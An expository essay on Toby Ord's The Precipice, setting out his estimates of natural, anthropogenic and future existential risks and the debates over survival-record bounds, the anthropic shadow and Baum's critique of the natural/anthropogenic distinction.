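# Natural, anthropogenic and future risks in Toby Ord's The Precipice

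## The three categories and Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord examines the dangers that could end humanity's future or permanently ruin it. His earlier work was on global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charities they judge highly effective, and helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. He says he was reluctant to start working on the long-term future.

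Ord argues that humanity's power has grown enormously while its wisdom has barely grown. Since the first atomic bomb test in 1945, people have had some ability to destroy their own future, and Ord calls the period that began then "the Precipice". He thinks it can last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either reduce the risk or suffer an existential catastrophe. He puts the risk of such a catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would have about a 48% chance of getting through four centuries, or (5/6)⁴, and a 16% chance of getting through ten. Ord is still somewhat optimistic. Aird's (2020) database of published existential risk estimates lists Ord's guess that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and ending up with something close to the best future open to it.

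Part One of The Precipice makes the moral case for caring about existential risks, Part Two covers the science behind them, and Part Three compares them and proposes what to do. Part Two divides the risks into three chapters, titled "Natural Risks", "Anthropogenic Risks" and "Future Risks". Ord's estimates appear together in a single table in Part Three, which is not organized by these chapters.

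### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens to cause one. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, for outcomes that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently limit its potential.

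Ord uses "humanity" loosely. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview about *The Precipice*, he said that he sometimes writes of humanity "or our rightful heirs", which could include evolved descendants or even digital beings, as long as they could fulfil the potential that people have now. He does not count a new intelligent species that happened to arise after humans had died out.

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent:

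- **Extinction** leaves a world without humans.
- **Unrecoverable collapse** leaves a world without civilisation, and with no way of getting it back.
- **Unrecoverable dystopia** leaves civilisation standing but stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value.

The requirement of permanence excludes even some very deadly catastrophes. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, and perhaps one in ten worldwide, yet Ord does not think it even threatened an existential catastrophe, because European civilisation did not collapse. A war that killed most people alive would not qualify either if the survivors eventually rebuilt. But a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would meet the definition even if it killed no one.

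On Ord's definition, the catastrophe happens when humanity loses its potential, which may be well before the deaths. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) drew out this point in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If an asteroid were approaching, the catastrophe would fall at the last moment when a deflection mission could still have launched, or when people could still have begun to stockpile enough food, and the impact might come years later. With climate change, the gap could be centuries. Ord's estimates of the chance of catastrophe "within the next 100 years" therefore include every case in which humanity passes the point of no return by about 2120, even if the collapse comes later.

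### What the three chapters cover

The chapter on natural risks covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanic eruptions and stellar explosions such as supernovae, with a shorter section on other natural hazards. Asteroids are the best understood. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers treat those more than 10 kilometres across as extinction threats, know of four in orbits near the Earth, and believe they have found them all. The chance of one that size hitting Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. For the coming century it is at most a hundredth of that, since astronomers have plotted the paths of the known ones and none leads to Earth. Comets are more worrying because very large ones are about as likely to hit as very large asteroids, but often travel faster and are harder to detect early or deflect. The chapter closes with the total natural risk, which Ord argues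 must be low because humanity has already survived some 2,000 centuries of exposure to natural hazards.

The chapter "Anthropogenic Risks" covers only man-made dangers that already exist: nuclear weapons, climate change, and other environmental damage such as the loss of biodiversity or the exhaustion of critical resources. Ord had expected to show fairly easily that climate change could not be much of an existential risk, but he found this harder than expected. A paper in *Nature* concluded that no amount of carbon dioxide could set off a runaway greenhouse effect that strips the Earth of its oceans, but scientists were less sure about a "moist greenhouse", a related process that might cause about 40°C of warming.

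The chapter on future risks has sections on pandemics, unaligned AI, dystopian scenarios and "other risks", according to the table of contents reproduced by Menrva Books. Unaligned AI is advanced AI that pursues goals other than those people want it to pursue. The "other risks" are nanotechnology, microbes that a spacecraft might carry back from another planet, hostile aliens, and scientific experiments so radical that nobody can be sure they are safe. Ord also puts naturally arising pandemics in this chapter, although they already occur, because he thinks modern society has changed how they start and spread.

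### The estimates

These are Ord's estimates of the chance that each cause brings about an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Ord's own table does not include the percentages or the last column, which shows where in the book he discusses each risk.

| Cause | Chance within 100 years | As a percentage | Chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | Natural |
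| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Natural |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | Natural |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** | |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Anthropogenic |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Anthropogenic |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Anthropogenic |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Future |
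| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | Future |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | Future |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | Future |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | Future |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** | |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** | |

The last two totals are the same because natural risk is too small to affect Ord's rounded figures. Supervolcanoes account for nearly all of the natural risk, and Ord rates them a hundred times as dangerous as asteroids and comets together.

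Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 6 includes collapse and dystopia as well as human extinction, and he does not say how much of it is extinction. People often misreport it as the chance of extinction alone, as Wiblin and colleagues do when they introduce the book.

### The same figures by chapter

The book covers the risks in three chapters, but the table has only two groups, natural and anthropogenic. It lists everything from the future chapter under "anthropogenic", including the pandemics Ord calls "natural" (his quotation marks), and gives no total for future risks. The 1 in 6 for "total anthropogenic risk" therefore includes the future risks, which a reader who remembers the chapter titles could easily miss. Nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage, the risks in the anthropogenic chapter, together come to 3 in 1,000.

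Adding up Ord's entries chapter by chapter makes the difference plain. The sums are not his.

| Chapter | Sum of its entries | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Natural risks | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Anthropogenic risks | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Future risks | 18.7% | 98.4% |
| All three | 19.0% | 100% |

Roughly 98% of the risk that Ord sees belongs to the future chapter, and unaligned AI alone makes up a little over half of the total. The entry for unforeseen risks is hard to place, since by definition no chapter describes them, but the future chapter still has 98% of the remaining risk without it.

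The regrouping also fits the broad pattern Ord described. In a passage that AISafety.info's *What are existential risks (x-risks)?* quotes, he puts anthropogenic risks at more than 1,000 times natural ones, and the risks from future technologies at roughly 100 times those from existing technologies. The estimates give a ratio of about 1,700 for the first comparison (1 in 6 divided by 1 in 10,000) and about 62 for the second (18.7% divided by 0.3%), which is close enough to 100 for figures this rough.

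Why do the entries add up to 19% when Ord's total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%? Simple addition overstates the total if more than one of these catastrophes could be on the way in the same century, because it counts that century twice. The usual correction is to treat the risks as independent and multiply together the chances of escaping each one. Leaving out the entries too small to matter, that is

0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.82,

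where the first factor is the chance of escaping a catastrophe from unaligned AI, the two after it are for engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, 0.98 is for the other anthropogenic risks, and the last three are for nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage. An 82% chance of escaping everything leaves about an 18% chance of catastrophe, or 1 in 5.6, which is close to 1 in 6.

Independence is only an assumption. A world that is careless with AI may well be careless with pathogens too, and if the risks tend to occur together, they overlap more and the total is lower. Whatever the links between the risks, the total must lie between 10%, the largest single estimate, and 19%, the sum of all the estimates.

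### How Ord means the numbers

Ord presents the figures in the table as his own subjective estimates, not as a summary of scientific findings. In the chapters on particular risks he reports scientists' figures where they exist, such as the chance of a large asteroid strike, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that he tried to "cordon off" his subjective estimates in the table. Even the asteroid entry needs a good deal of judgement, because nobody knows how likely people would be to deflect the asteroid, or to survive on stored food after an impact. He does not claim that his discussion of a risk must lead readers to the same number. He gives numbers anyway because words like "serious" or "severe" are too vague. They could describe a one-in-a-million risk, which is enough to make putting on a seat belt worthwhile, or a risk thousands of times greater.

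Ord intends the estimates to show only the right order of magnitude, and he warns in the caption that each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower. That is about the error one would expect from rounding to the nearest power of ten, since the halfway point between neighbouring powers on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 3.2 from each.

A factor of 3 changes the total a great deal for some entries and hardly at all for others. Tripling every natural risk raises the total by about 0.02 percentage points. Tripling the figure for unaligned AI, with the other risks unchanged and combined as before, doubles the total to about 36%, while dividing it by three lowers the total to about 12%. The ranking of the chapters is much less sensitive to such errors than the total is. Even if Ord had set every future entry three times too high and every anthropogenic entry three times too low, the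 future chapter would still hold about 87% of the summed risk. To overturn the ranking, a critic has to argue that the future entries are wrong by far more than the factor of 3 in the caption.

Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 assumes that humanity will respond to the danger, whereas many forecasts of this kind assume "business as usual", a world that goes on giving the danger about as little attention as it does now. He expects that as AI and biotechnology mature, near misses and visible signs of their power will alarm people into acting, and he has already lowered his estimate to allow for this. His guess for business as usual is about 1 in 3. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, where humanity will probably take one out and could take out practically both if it really tried. He suggests that 1 in 3 might be the better headline figure, as a measure of how much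 there is to gain from acting. He kept 1 in 6 for the table partly because "business as usual" is hard to define, and partly because a probability ordinarily means one's best guess at what will actually happen.

Ord returned to the figures in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024. He did not issue new ones, saying that he had rounded the originals and that none had moved very far. He said climate risk had fallen, because emissions had turned out to be well below the worst pathway and climate scientists had narrowed the range of warming they thought likely. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching expiry of the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States had raised nuclear risk, he said. For pandemics and AI, which account for most of his total, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

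## Does humanity's long survival show that natural risks are small?

Ord bases his case for a low total natural risk largely on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural risk were high, surviving this long would have taken extraordinary luck.

The chance that humanity would survive 2,000 centuries depends on the risk in each one. When Ord explained the argument to Wiblin and colleagues, he began with a risk of 1% a century, which makes the chance of survival 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 540 million. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 a century, the chance is about 37%, and at Ord's own figure of 1 in 10,000 it is 82%. Humanity's survival therefore nearly rules out a risk of 1% a century, but it favours 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 2,000 by only about two to one.

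According to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, Ord is extremely confident that natural extinction risk is below 0.34% a century, a level at which humanity would have had roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting this long. His best guess is that the risk is below 0.05% (1 in 2,000) a century. To justify a lower figure, he needs longer records or what scientists know about particular hazards.

The argument is attractive mainly because it covers hazards nobody has thought of. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make craters, and they discovered gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from distant galaxies) by accident, with satellites built to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Ord sees no particular sign that such discoveries are slowing down, so any list of natural dangers is probably incomplete. But humanity has already lived for 2,000 centuries with any natural hazard that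 people discover next year.

### From survival to an upper bound

Ord also helped to work the argument out formally. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that a species faces the same chance of dying out every year. They write this extinction rate as μ. The chance of lasting at least t years is then

e^(−μt),

which is the same calculation as 0.99²⁰⁰⁰ with time running continuously. Here t is known and μ is not, so they use the formula to score each possible rate by how well it predicts the survival record. A rate near zero predicts survival almost with certainty and scores close to 1. The score of any other rate, compared with that one, is its relative likelihood.

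To get an upper bound, one picks a relative likelihood low enough to count as a poor fit and solves for μ. For a relative likelihood of 0.1 and a record of 200,000 years,

μ = ln(10) / 200,000 ≈ 2.303 / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115,

or about 1 in 87,000 a year. A relative likelihood of one in a million replaces ln(10) with ln(1,000,000), which is about 13.8, and the bound becomes 1 in 14,000 a year. A longer record lowers both in proportion. The table gives the results for the four starting points in the paper, with the yearly bounds converted to centuries.

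| Start of the record | Length in years | Bound at 0.1, per year | Per century | Bound at one in a million, per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 430 |
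| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000 a century, is below every bound in the table, but only the bound in the last row is close to it. The 200,000-year record alone would not put natural risk below 1 in 1,000, his estimate for nuclear war. The 2-million-year record gives a much lower bound, but it is weaker evidence about how long a single species is likely to last, because a genus survives as long as any one of its species does. Several human species died out during those 2 million years, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals.

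The bound does not depend heavily on the assumption of a constant extinction rate. Fossil data fit that assumption fairly well for many groups of species, and if the rate has varied, the same bound applies to its average over the period. The method does require today's risk to be no higher than that average, which critics dispute for a civilisation as interconnected as today's.

### What a relative likelihood leaves out

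A relative likelihood of 0.1 for an extinction rate means that the survival record is a tenth as probable at that rate as at a rate near zero. It does not mean that the rate has a 10% chance of being true. Calculating the probability that a rate is true also requires a prior, meaning how probable each rate seemed before looking at the record.

Suppose the natural extinction rate is either 1 in 87,000 a year or almost zero. Someone who initially thought these equally likely should, given humanity's long survival, assign the higher rate a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who was initially 90% sure of the higher rate should still give it about 47%.

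The prior also affects the result when every extinction rate is possible. If the prior is spread evenly over all rates, humanity's survival leaves a 10% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 a year, which happens to match the chance of surviving this long at that rate. If the prior instead gives equal weight to each power of ten between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000, the chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 is only about 0.6%. Priors matter much less for the bound of 1 in 14,000, because a person would have to start out a million times more confident in that rate than in a rate near zero to end up undecided between them.

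### The anthropic shadow

Only survivors can examine a record of survival. If there were thousands of inhabited planets and disasters killed everyone on nearly all of them, people on the rest would still find an unbroken past and might conclude that they were safe. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, raised the problem for disasters that destroy whole planets, because observers will always find themselves on a planet that has so far escaped, however common such disasters are.

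Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, used their title phrase for the part of history that observers cannot see because it would have prevented their existence. They illustrate the effect with a simple model. A catastrophe happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in that period is

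PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose the catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P = 0.5) and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Among the cases where humanity survives, the catastrophe has then happened in 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. Survivors who took that share as the true chance of the catastrophe would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q falls to zero, and "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone. Extinction is such an event, so if the paper is right, Ord's argument is seriously undermined.

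Ord replies that survivors can still learn something from how long their species has lasted, even though nobody can observe their own extinction. If the risk were high, almost everyone who ever asked how high it was would be asking early in their species' history. Tegmark and Bostrom reason similarly about planets, arguing that if cosmic catastrophes were frequent, nearly all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours did.

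Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers, raised the difficulty that humans who had been around for a much shorter time might not yet have been clever enough to ask. Ord agreed that this is where "some complications come in". He said that nothing in the book actively relies on a theory of anthropic reasoning (how to reason from the fact that one exists to do the reasoning), but that some of these theories, if true, would create problems for claims he makes in it.

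### Four ways of waiting for observers

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure how much damage Koehler's difficulty could do. They suppose that humans must pass some further step, which they call observerhood, before they can study their own past. They then take it as given that humans reached this step before dying out, and ask how well each extinction rate predicts a 200,000-year record on that condition. The answer depends on how observerhood comes about, so they try four models:

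1. It comes in a single chance event, equally likely every year, such as a mutation that makes language possible.
2. It comes in a single chance event that grows likelier with time, perhaps because populations grow.
3. It takes several chance events, one after another.
4. It takes a fixed number of years, with no element of chance.

In the first model, the bounds change little. Even if observerhood is expected to take billions of years, the bound at 0.1 rises only from 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000 a year, and the stricter one from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few lineages that produce observers must do so quickly. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years while observerhood typically takes a million. Nearly every lineage dies out before producing observers, and the few that succeed take about 1,000 years on average. Their members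 would look back on a past much shorter than 200,000 years.

The second and third models behave in the same way under most settings. The exceptions are when the chance of observerhood rises very steeply or the number of steps is large, because both make it almost impossible for observers to arrive early. The fourth model rules out early arrival entirely by requiring a fixed wait of τ years. The relative likelihood then becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)), and only the years after the wait count as evidence. With a wait of 195,000 years, just 5,000 of the 200,000 count. The bound at a relative likelihood of 0.1 weakens to about 1 in 2,200 a year, or more than 4% a century, which is too high to show that natural risks are small.

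The paper rejects the idea that observers always take a fixed time to appear, because evolution and culture always involve some chance. In its example, the extinction rate is 1 in 10,000 a year and observers always take 200,000 years to appear. Humanity's chance of lasting long enough is then e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. Explaining humanity's long survival this way means accepting that we beat those odds, while holding that observers were even less likely to appear unusually quickly. Science within 10,000 years of the first modern humans does seem very improbable, but it takes great confidence to put the probability below 1 in 485 million.

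Settings close to a fixed wait have the same problem. For the second model to make a 200,000-year survival record unsurprising at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of a lineage developing observers must rise so steeply over time that, even among lineages that do develop them, fewer than one in a trillion do so within 10,000 years.

As evidence that the timing could have been different, the authors cite modern human behaviour such as symbolic art, which appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago. This shows that some groups developed such behaviour much earlier than others, but making art is very different from dating fossils, so it is weaker evidence of how early science could have begun.

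### Whether the correction is needed at all

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there was nothing to correct, even if the wait is fixed. The four models take for granted that humans became observers. But if extinction is likely and the wait is long, humans will probably never become observers, so the fact that they did is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that humans have lasted until now and became observers along the way, and its probability is

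(chance of having become observers by now, given survival until now) × e^(−μt).

The first factor is the same whatever the extinction rate is, so it cancels in any comparison between rates. That leaves the original e^(−μt), so the bounds are unchanged.

Thomas illustrates the idea with an imaginary Martian, Jill, whose existence does not depend on anything that happens on Earth. Jill can study Earth's history and treat 200,000 years of human survival as ordinary evidence of a low extinction rate. Jack, on Earth, knows all the same facts. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how either of them could learn anything about extinction from that.

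The same reasoning deals with the 5.5-fold error. Suppose people have survived eleven periods, with one eruption, and are choosing between P = 1/2 and P = 1/11. If they take their survival for granted, one eruption in eleven periods favours P = 1/2 by about 4 to 1, which is the anthropic shadow. But the chance of surviving all eleven periods was 39% if P = 1/11 and only 0.14% if P = 1/2, so survival favours the lower figure by about 280 to 1. Together the evidence favours 1/11, the rate the survivors observe, by about 70 to 1.

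This depends on how people should reason about chance events that affect how many people there will be, and Thomas admits that philosophers disagree about that. He thinks people should trust the known chances in the ordinary way. Someone could instead imagine not knowing who they are, and trust the chances from that starting point. Learning who they are would then be evidence for worlds with fewer people, including worlds where humanity dies out early. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which holds that extinction is more likely than people would otherwise think.

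The theory of anthropic reasoning is still unsettled. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe two rival principles. The self-indication assumption treats a person's existence as evidence for hypotheses that make it more likely, so it tends to favour universes with many observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were drawn at random from a larger group of observers, and the conclusion can change with the choice of group. Brewer et al. propose a third approach and argue that the choice of group makes no real difference if the group is large enough, but they leave the formal theory to a later paper.

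Some writers still accept the anthropic shadow. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks it shortens the time Earth will stay habitable by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases. He still expects at least millions of years, which implies a risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000 per century from disasters that would sterilise the planet.

Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, because it is odd to ignore something we know merely because we could not have observed the opposite. But the bound could hold even if he is wrong. To overturn it, a critic would have to show both that the wait for observers to appear is nearly fixed and that we should ignore the fact that they appeared at all.

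### Checking against other evidence

There is also evidence from other species, which this dispute barely affects because they could have died out without preventing anyone from studying them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare their bound with how long those species lasted. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a risk of about 1 in 5,600 per century for a typical species. Most of the other mammal estimates are several times lower. Among hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, the median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. These figures suggest a risk of around 1 in 10,000 per century, very close to Ord's estimate.

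Modern humans may well be safer than these comparisons imply, since they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. If only a mass extinction could threaten such a species, the five large ones in the past 540 million years suggest a risk of about 1 in 1,000,000 per century. Including 13 smaller ones raises the estimate to about 1 in 300,000.

The frequency of particular disasters also tests the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year, because a disaster that happened more often than that and reliably killed everyone would contradict it. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit about once every 6 million years, and the vast lava flows that geologists link to several mass extinctions occur every 20 to 30 million. One recent estimate puts supervolcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, far more often than the bound would allow if each one killed everyone. At that rate, however, humanity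 has already survived about a dozen.

The largest of them was the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. If Toba nearly killed everyone, humanity's long survival would look more like luck. Ćirković and colleagues cited a suggestion that only about 1,000 people survived, but most later evidence is against such a collapse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most great apes show no population crash at the time. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) uses stone tools to trace human occupation at Dhaba across the eruption. A climate record in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (2026) suggests modest cooling in eastern Africa and a drought of less than two years.

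Toba may have affected some places more severely. According to *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026), there is a gap in the archaeological record of south-eastern Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and Toba could be part of the reason. But a 20,000-year gap is hard to attribute to a single eruption, and a local extinction is far from a global one. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviews the evidence and considers it unlikely that Toba nearly wiped people out.

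### Why the method says little about nuclear weapons

It is tempting to run the same calculation on nuclear weapons and compare the results. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, shows what happens with a formula from the engineering literature for things that have never yet failed. After n periods without a failure, it puts the chance of failure in the next period at

1/(3n).

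This method gives an annual risk of about 2 in a million for 200,000 years without extinction. It gives 1/231, or about 0.4% a year, for the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon in 1945 and Baum's paper. That would add up to about 35% over a century, about 350 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

Yet the nuclear figure depends only on the number of years survived, 77. It is about 2,600 times the natural figure because 200,000 is about 2,600 times 77. The same formula would give a harmless gadget that went on sale a year ago a 1/3 chance of ending humanity in the coming year. It gives high probabilities for anything new because a short record cannot rule out high risks. By the method behind the natural bound, even a rate of 3% a year has a relative likelihood of 0.1 after 77 years of survival.

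Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that humanity's survival record does not show that man-made risks are high, only that we lack the reassurance about them that it gives us about natural risks. He also allowed that the record might be slightly reassuring about man-made risks if humanity survived past disasters because it is resilient, and not just because the disasters were rare.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they rely on other evidence for this, which they admit is much more speculative. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. But 1962 was not a typical year, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is their assumption.

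## Do the three categories divide risks well?

### Where Ord draws the line

People and everything they build are part of nature, so in one sense every risk is natural. Ord conceded this to Wiblin and colleagues and, as a practical solution, proposed drawing the line where the survival argument stops working. A risk counts as natural if it comes from nature and has not been growing, because humanity's 2,000 centuries of survival are then evidence about it.

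Ord's division therefore depends on evidence as well as cause, as pandemics show. A virus that jumps from a wild animal to a farmer is natural in the ordinary sense, but Ord leaves it out of his natural chapter because human activity may have increased the risk. In an extreme case, European colonists carried natural pathogens across the Atlantic on their ships. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that these diseases killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas.

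Ord also sees changes that lower the risk from pandemics, such as the germ theory of disease, antibiotics, quarantine and the spread of people across the world. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it is hard to be sure how the changes balance out, and that he puts the risk from "natural" pandemics in the same range as the total natural risk. This position is slightly awkward because, if pandemics have changed too much for the survival record to cover them, the record is only a weak reason for choosing 1 in 10,000. The figure then depends on Ord's judgement that the changes roughly cancel.

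In *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, Manheim (2018) argues that history is weaker evidence about the risk of natural pandemics than earlier analysts assumed, because historical data suffer from selection biases and the underlying risk changes over time. Those analysts had reasoned informally that the worst natural pandemics must be rare because history contains almost none.

Baum, drawing on Manheim, explains how a deadly disease could be missing from the record. Early in human history, it might have killed one isolated group and left no archaeological trace, whereas today it could reach every continent. If such a disease appeared once every thousand years, humanity could have survived 200 of them, losing a few small groups each time. Humanity's survival would then mostly show that those groups rarely met outsiders.

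This makes the risk more uncertain but does not show that it is high. Manheim discusses disasters that kill tens to hundreds of millions of people, far short of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, since the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them.

### Baum's case against the distinction

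Baum extends the argument from pandemics to nearly every natural hazard. He uses a standard framework from disaster research that divides a risk into hazard (the source of danger), exposure (the population in its path) and vulnerability (how badly that population would suffer). "Natural" describes only the hazard. People affect exposure when they build refuges, and they affect vulnerability through the food, power and transport systems they depend on. The final severity therefore depends on human activity, unless the hazard would kill everyone whatever they did.

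The survival argument assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen. Baum accepts that the hazards have probably been steady, because it would be an odd coincidence if asteroids or volcanoes became more dangerous just as civilisation appeared. But the people facing them have changed enormously. He imagines a future population with no subsistence farmers, hit by a disaster that only subsistence farmers could survive. Earlier humans' survival of similar disasters would be little reason to expect this population to survive.

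His other main objection is that the survival record is evidence about only part of what Ord estimates. Ord's estimates cover unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. The record covers 200,000 years without extinction, but civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and modern global civilisation is far younger.

How much this matters depends on how bad a collapse would be in the long run. Baum measures this with a ratio:

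w = (expected loss of future value from collapse) / (expected loss of future value from extinction).

If survivors had a 90% chance of recovering fully, and a future without recovery were worth almost nothing, w would be 0.1. A collapse ten times as likely as extinction would then be an equally serious risk. In Ord's terms, 0.1 would be the chance that the collapse turned out to be an existential catastrophe. Baum does not estimate w, but he thinks it may be wrong to assume w is close to 0 or 1.

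He then goes through the main natural hazards and asks how modern society has changed each one.

| Hazard | What humanity has survived | What is different now |
|---|---|---|
| Ice ages | One or two cycles of glacial and warmer periods | Civilisation has never been through a full cycle, but greenhouse gases may delay the next ice age by at least 30,000 years |
| Pandemics | Unknown, since early outbreaks may have left no trace | More contact with wildlife, factory farms, dense cities and air travel, but also modern medicine |
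| Asteroids and comets | Possibly many impacts large enough to cause a collapse today | Militaries might mistake an impact for a nuclear attack; seven impacts between 1990 and 2018 drew some military reaction |
| Volcanic eruptions | Toba and several other very large eruptions | Even a smaller eruption could disrupt world trade if it struck somewhere like Taiwan or the Strait of Malacca |
| Solar storms | Hundreds of severe storms, with almost no harm | Power networks, satellites and missile warning systems |
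| Stellar explosions | None close enough to kill everyone | Nothing, because people still could not survive one |

Solar storms are his clearest example. The Sun sometimes throws out bursts of radiation and charged material that disrupt electrical equipment. The best-known storm, the Carrington event of 1859, interfered with telegraphs. Researchers estimate that storms of that size occur once every 100, 150 or 500 years, so humanity has probably lived through 400 to 2,000 of them. They did almost no harm because there was nothing electrical to damage. The only comparable storm since 1859 that Baum mentions came in 1921, when people relied on electricity far less than they do now.

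Some studies estimate that such a storm today would cause trillions of dollars of damage and that recovery would take several years. Larger storms struck in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE, but researchers have studied less what a storm of that size would do today. A storm could also cause a disaster indirectly. In 1967, one interfered with an American missile warning system in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming their radar before an attack.

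Baum notes that existing studies do not suggest a solar storm would cause civilisation to collapse, although none has examined the question directly. But even a small chance of existential catastrophe would matter to Ord's total for natural risk. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one Carrington-sized storm in a century is between 18% and 63%. Solar storms alone would equal Ord's whole estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000, if about 1 in 1,800 of those storms led to an existential catastrophe at the lower rate, or 1 in 6,300 at the higher rate. If 1% did, the risk would be between 0.2% and 0.6% a century, which is higher than his estimate for nuclear war but far below the 18.7% in his chapter on future risks. Baum's argument could therefore overturn Ord's figure for natural risk much more easily than his ranking of the chapters.

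Baum concludes that it may be best to abandon the distinction between natural and anthropogenic risks. He worries that the word "natural" draws attention away from the human side of these disasters. Many of the best precautions, such as hardening infrastructure, making communities more self-sufficient and planning for emergencies, also work for both kinds of risk. He does not try to calculate how large natural risks are, and says only that some may be large.

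### How well the line survives

Ord has a good reply on extinction. He told Wiblin and colleagues that humans spent about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years in Africa alone, where a change in one continent's climate might have threatened all of them. People now live on many continents and grow many more kinds of crops. The survival record may therefore make today's extinction risk look higher than it is. Baum agrees that these changes have probably reduced some risks.

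The reply is less convincing for collapse. Having people on every continent makes it more likely that some would survive, but it does not keep a global economy running. Ord must also claim that survivors would probably rebuild, and according to Baum, he does think a full recovery is very likely in most cases. Baum and several colleagues were less optimistic in a more detailed analysis in 2019. There is little evidence either way, because no advanced global civilisation has ever collapsed. Baum also suggests that recovery might keep failing if severe solar storms arrive every few centuries, because each new civilisation might collapse before it had protected its power networks or settled beyond Earth.

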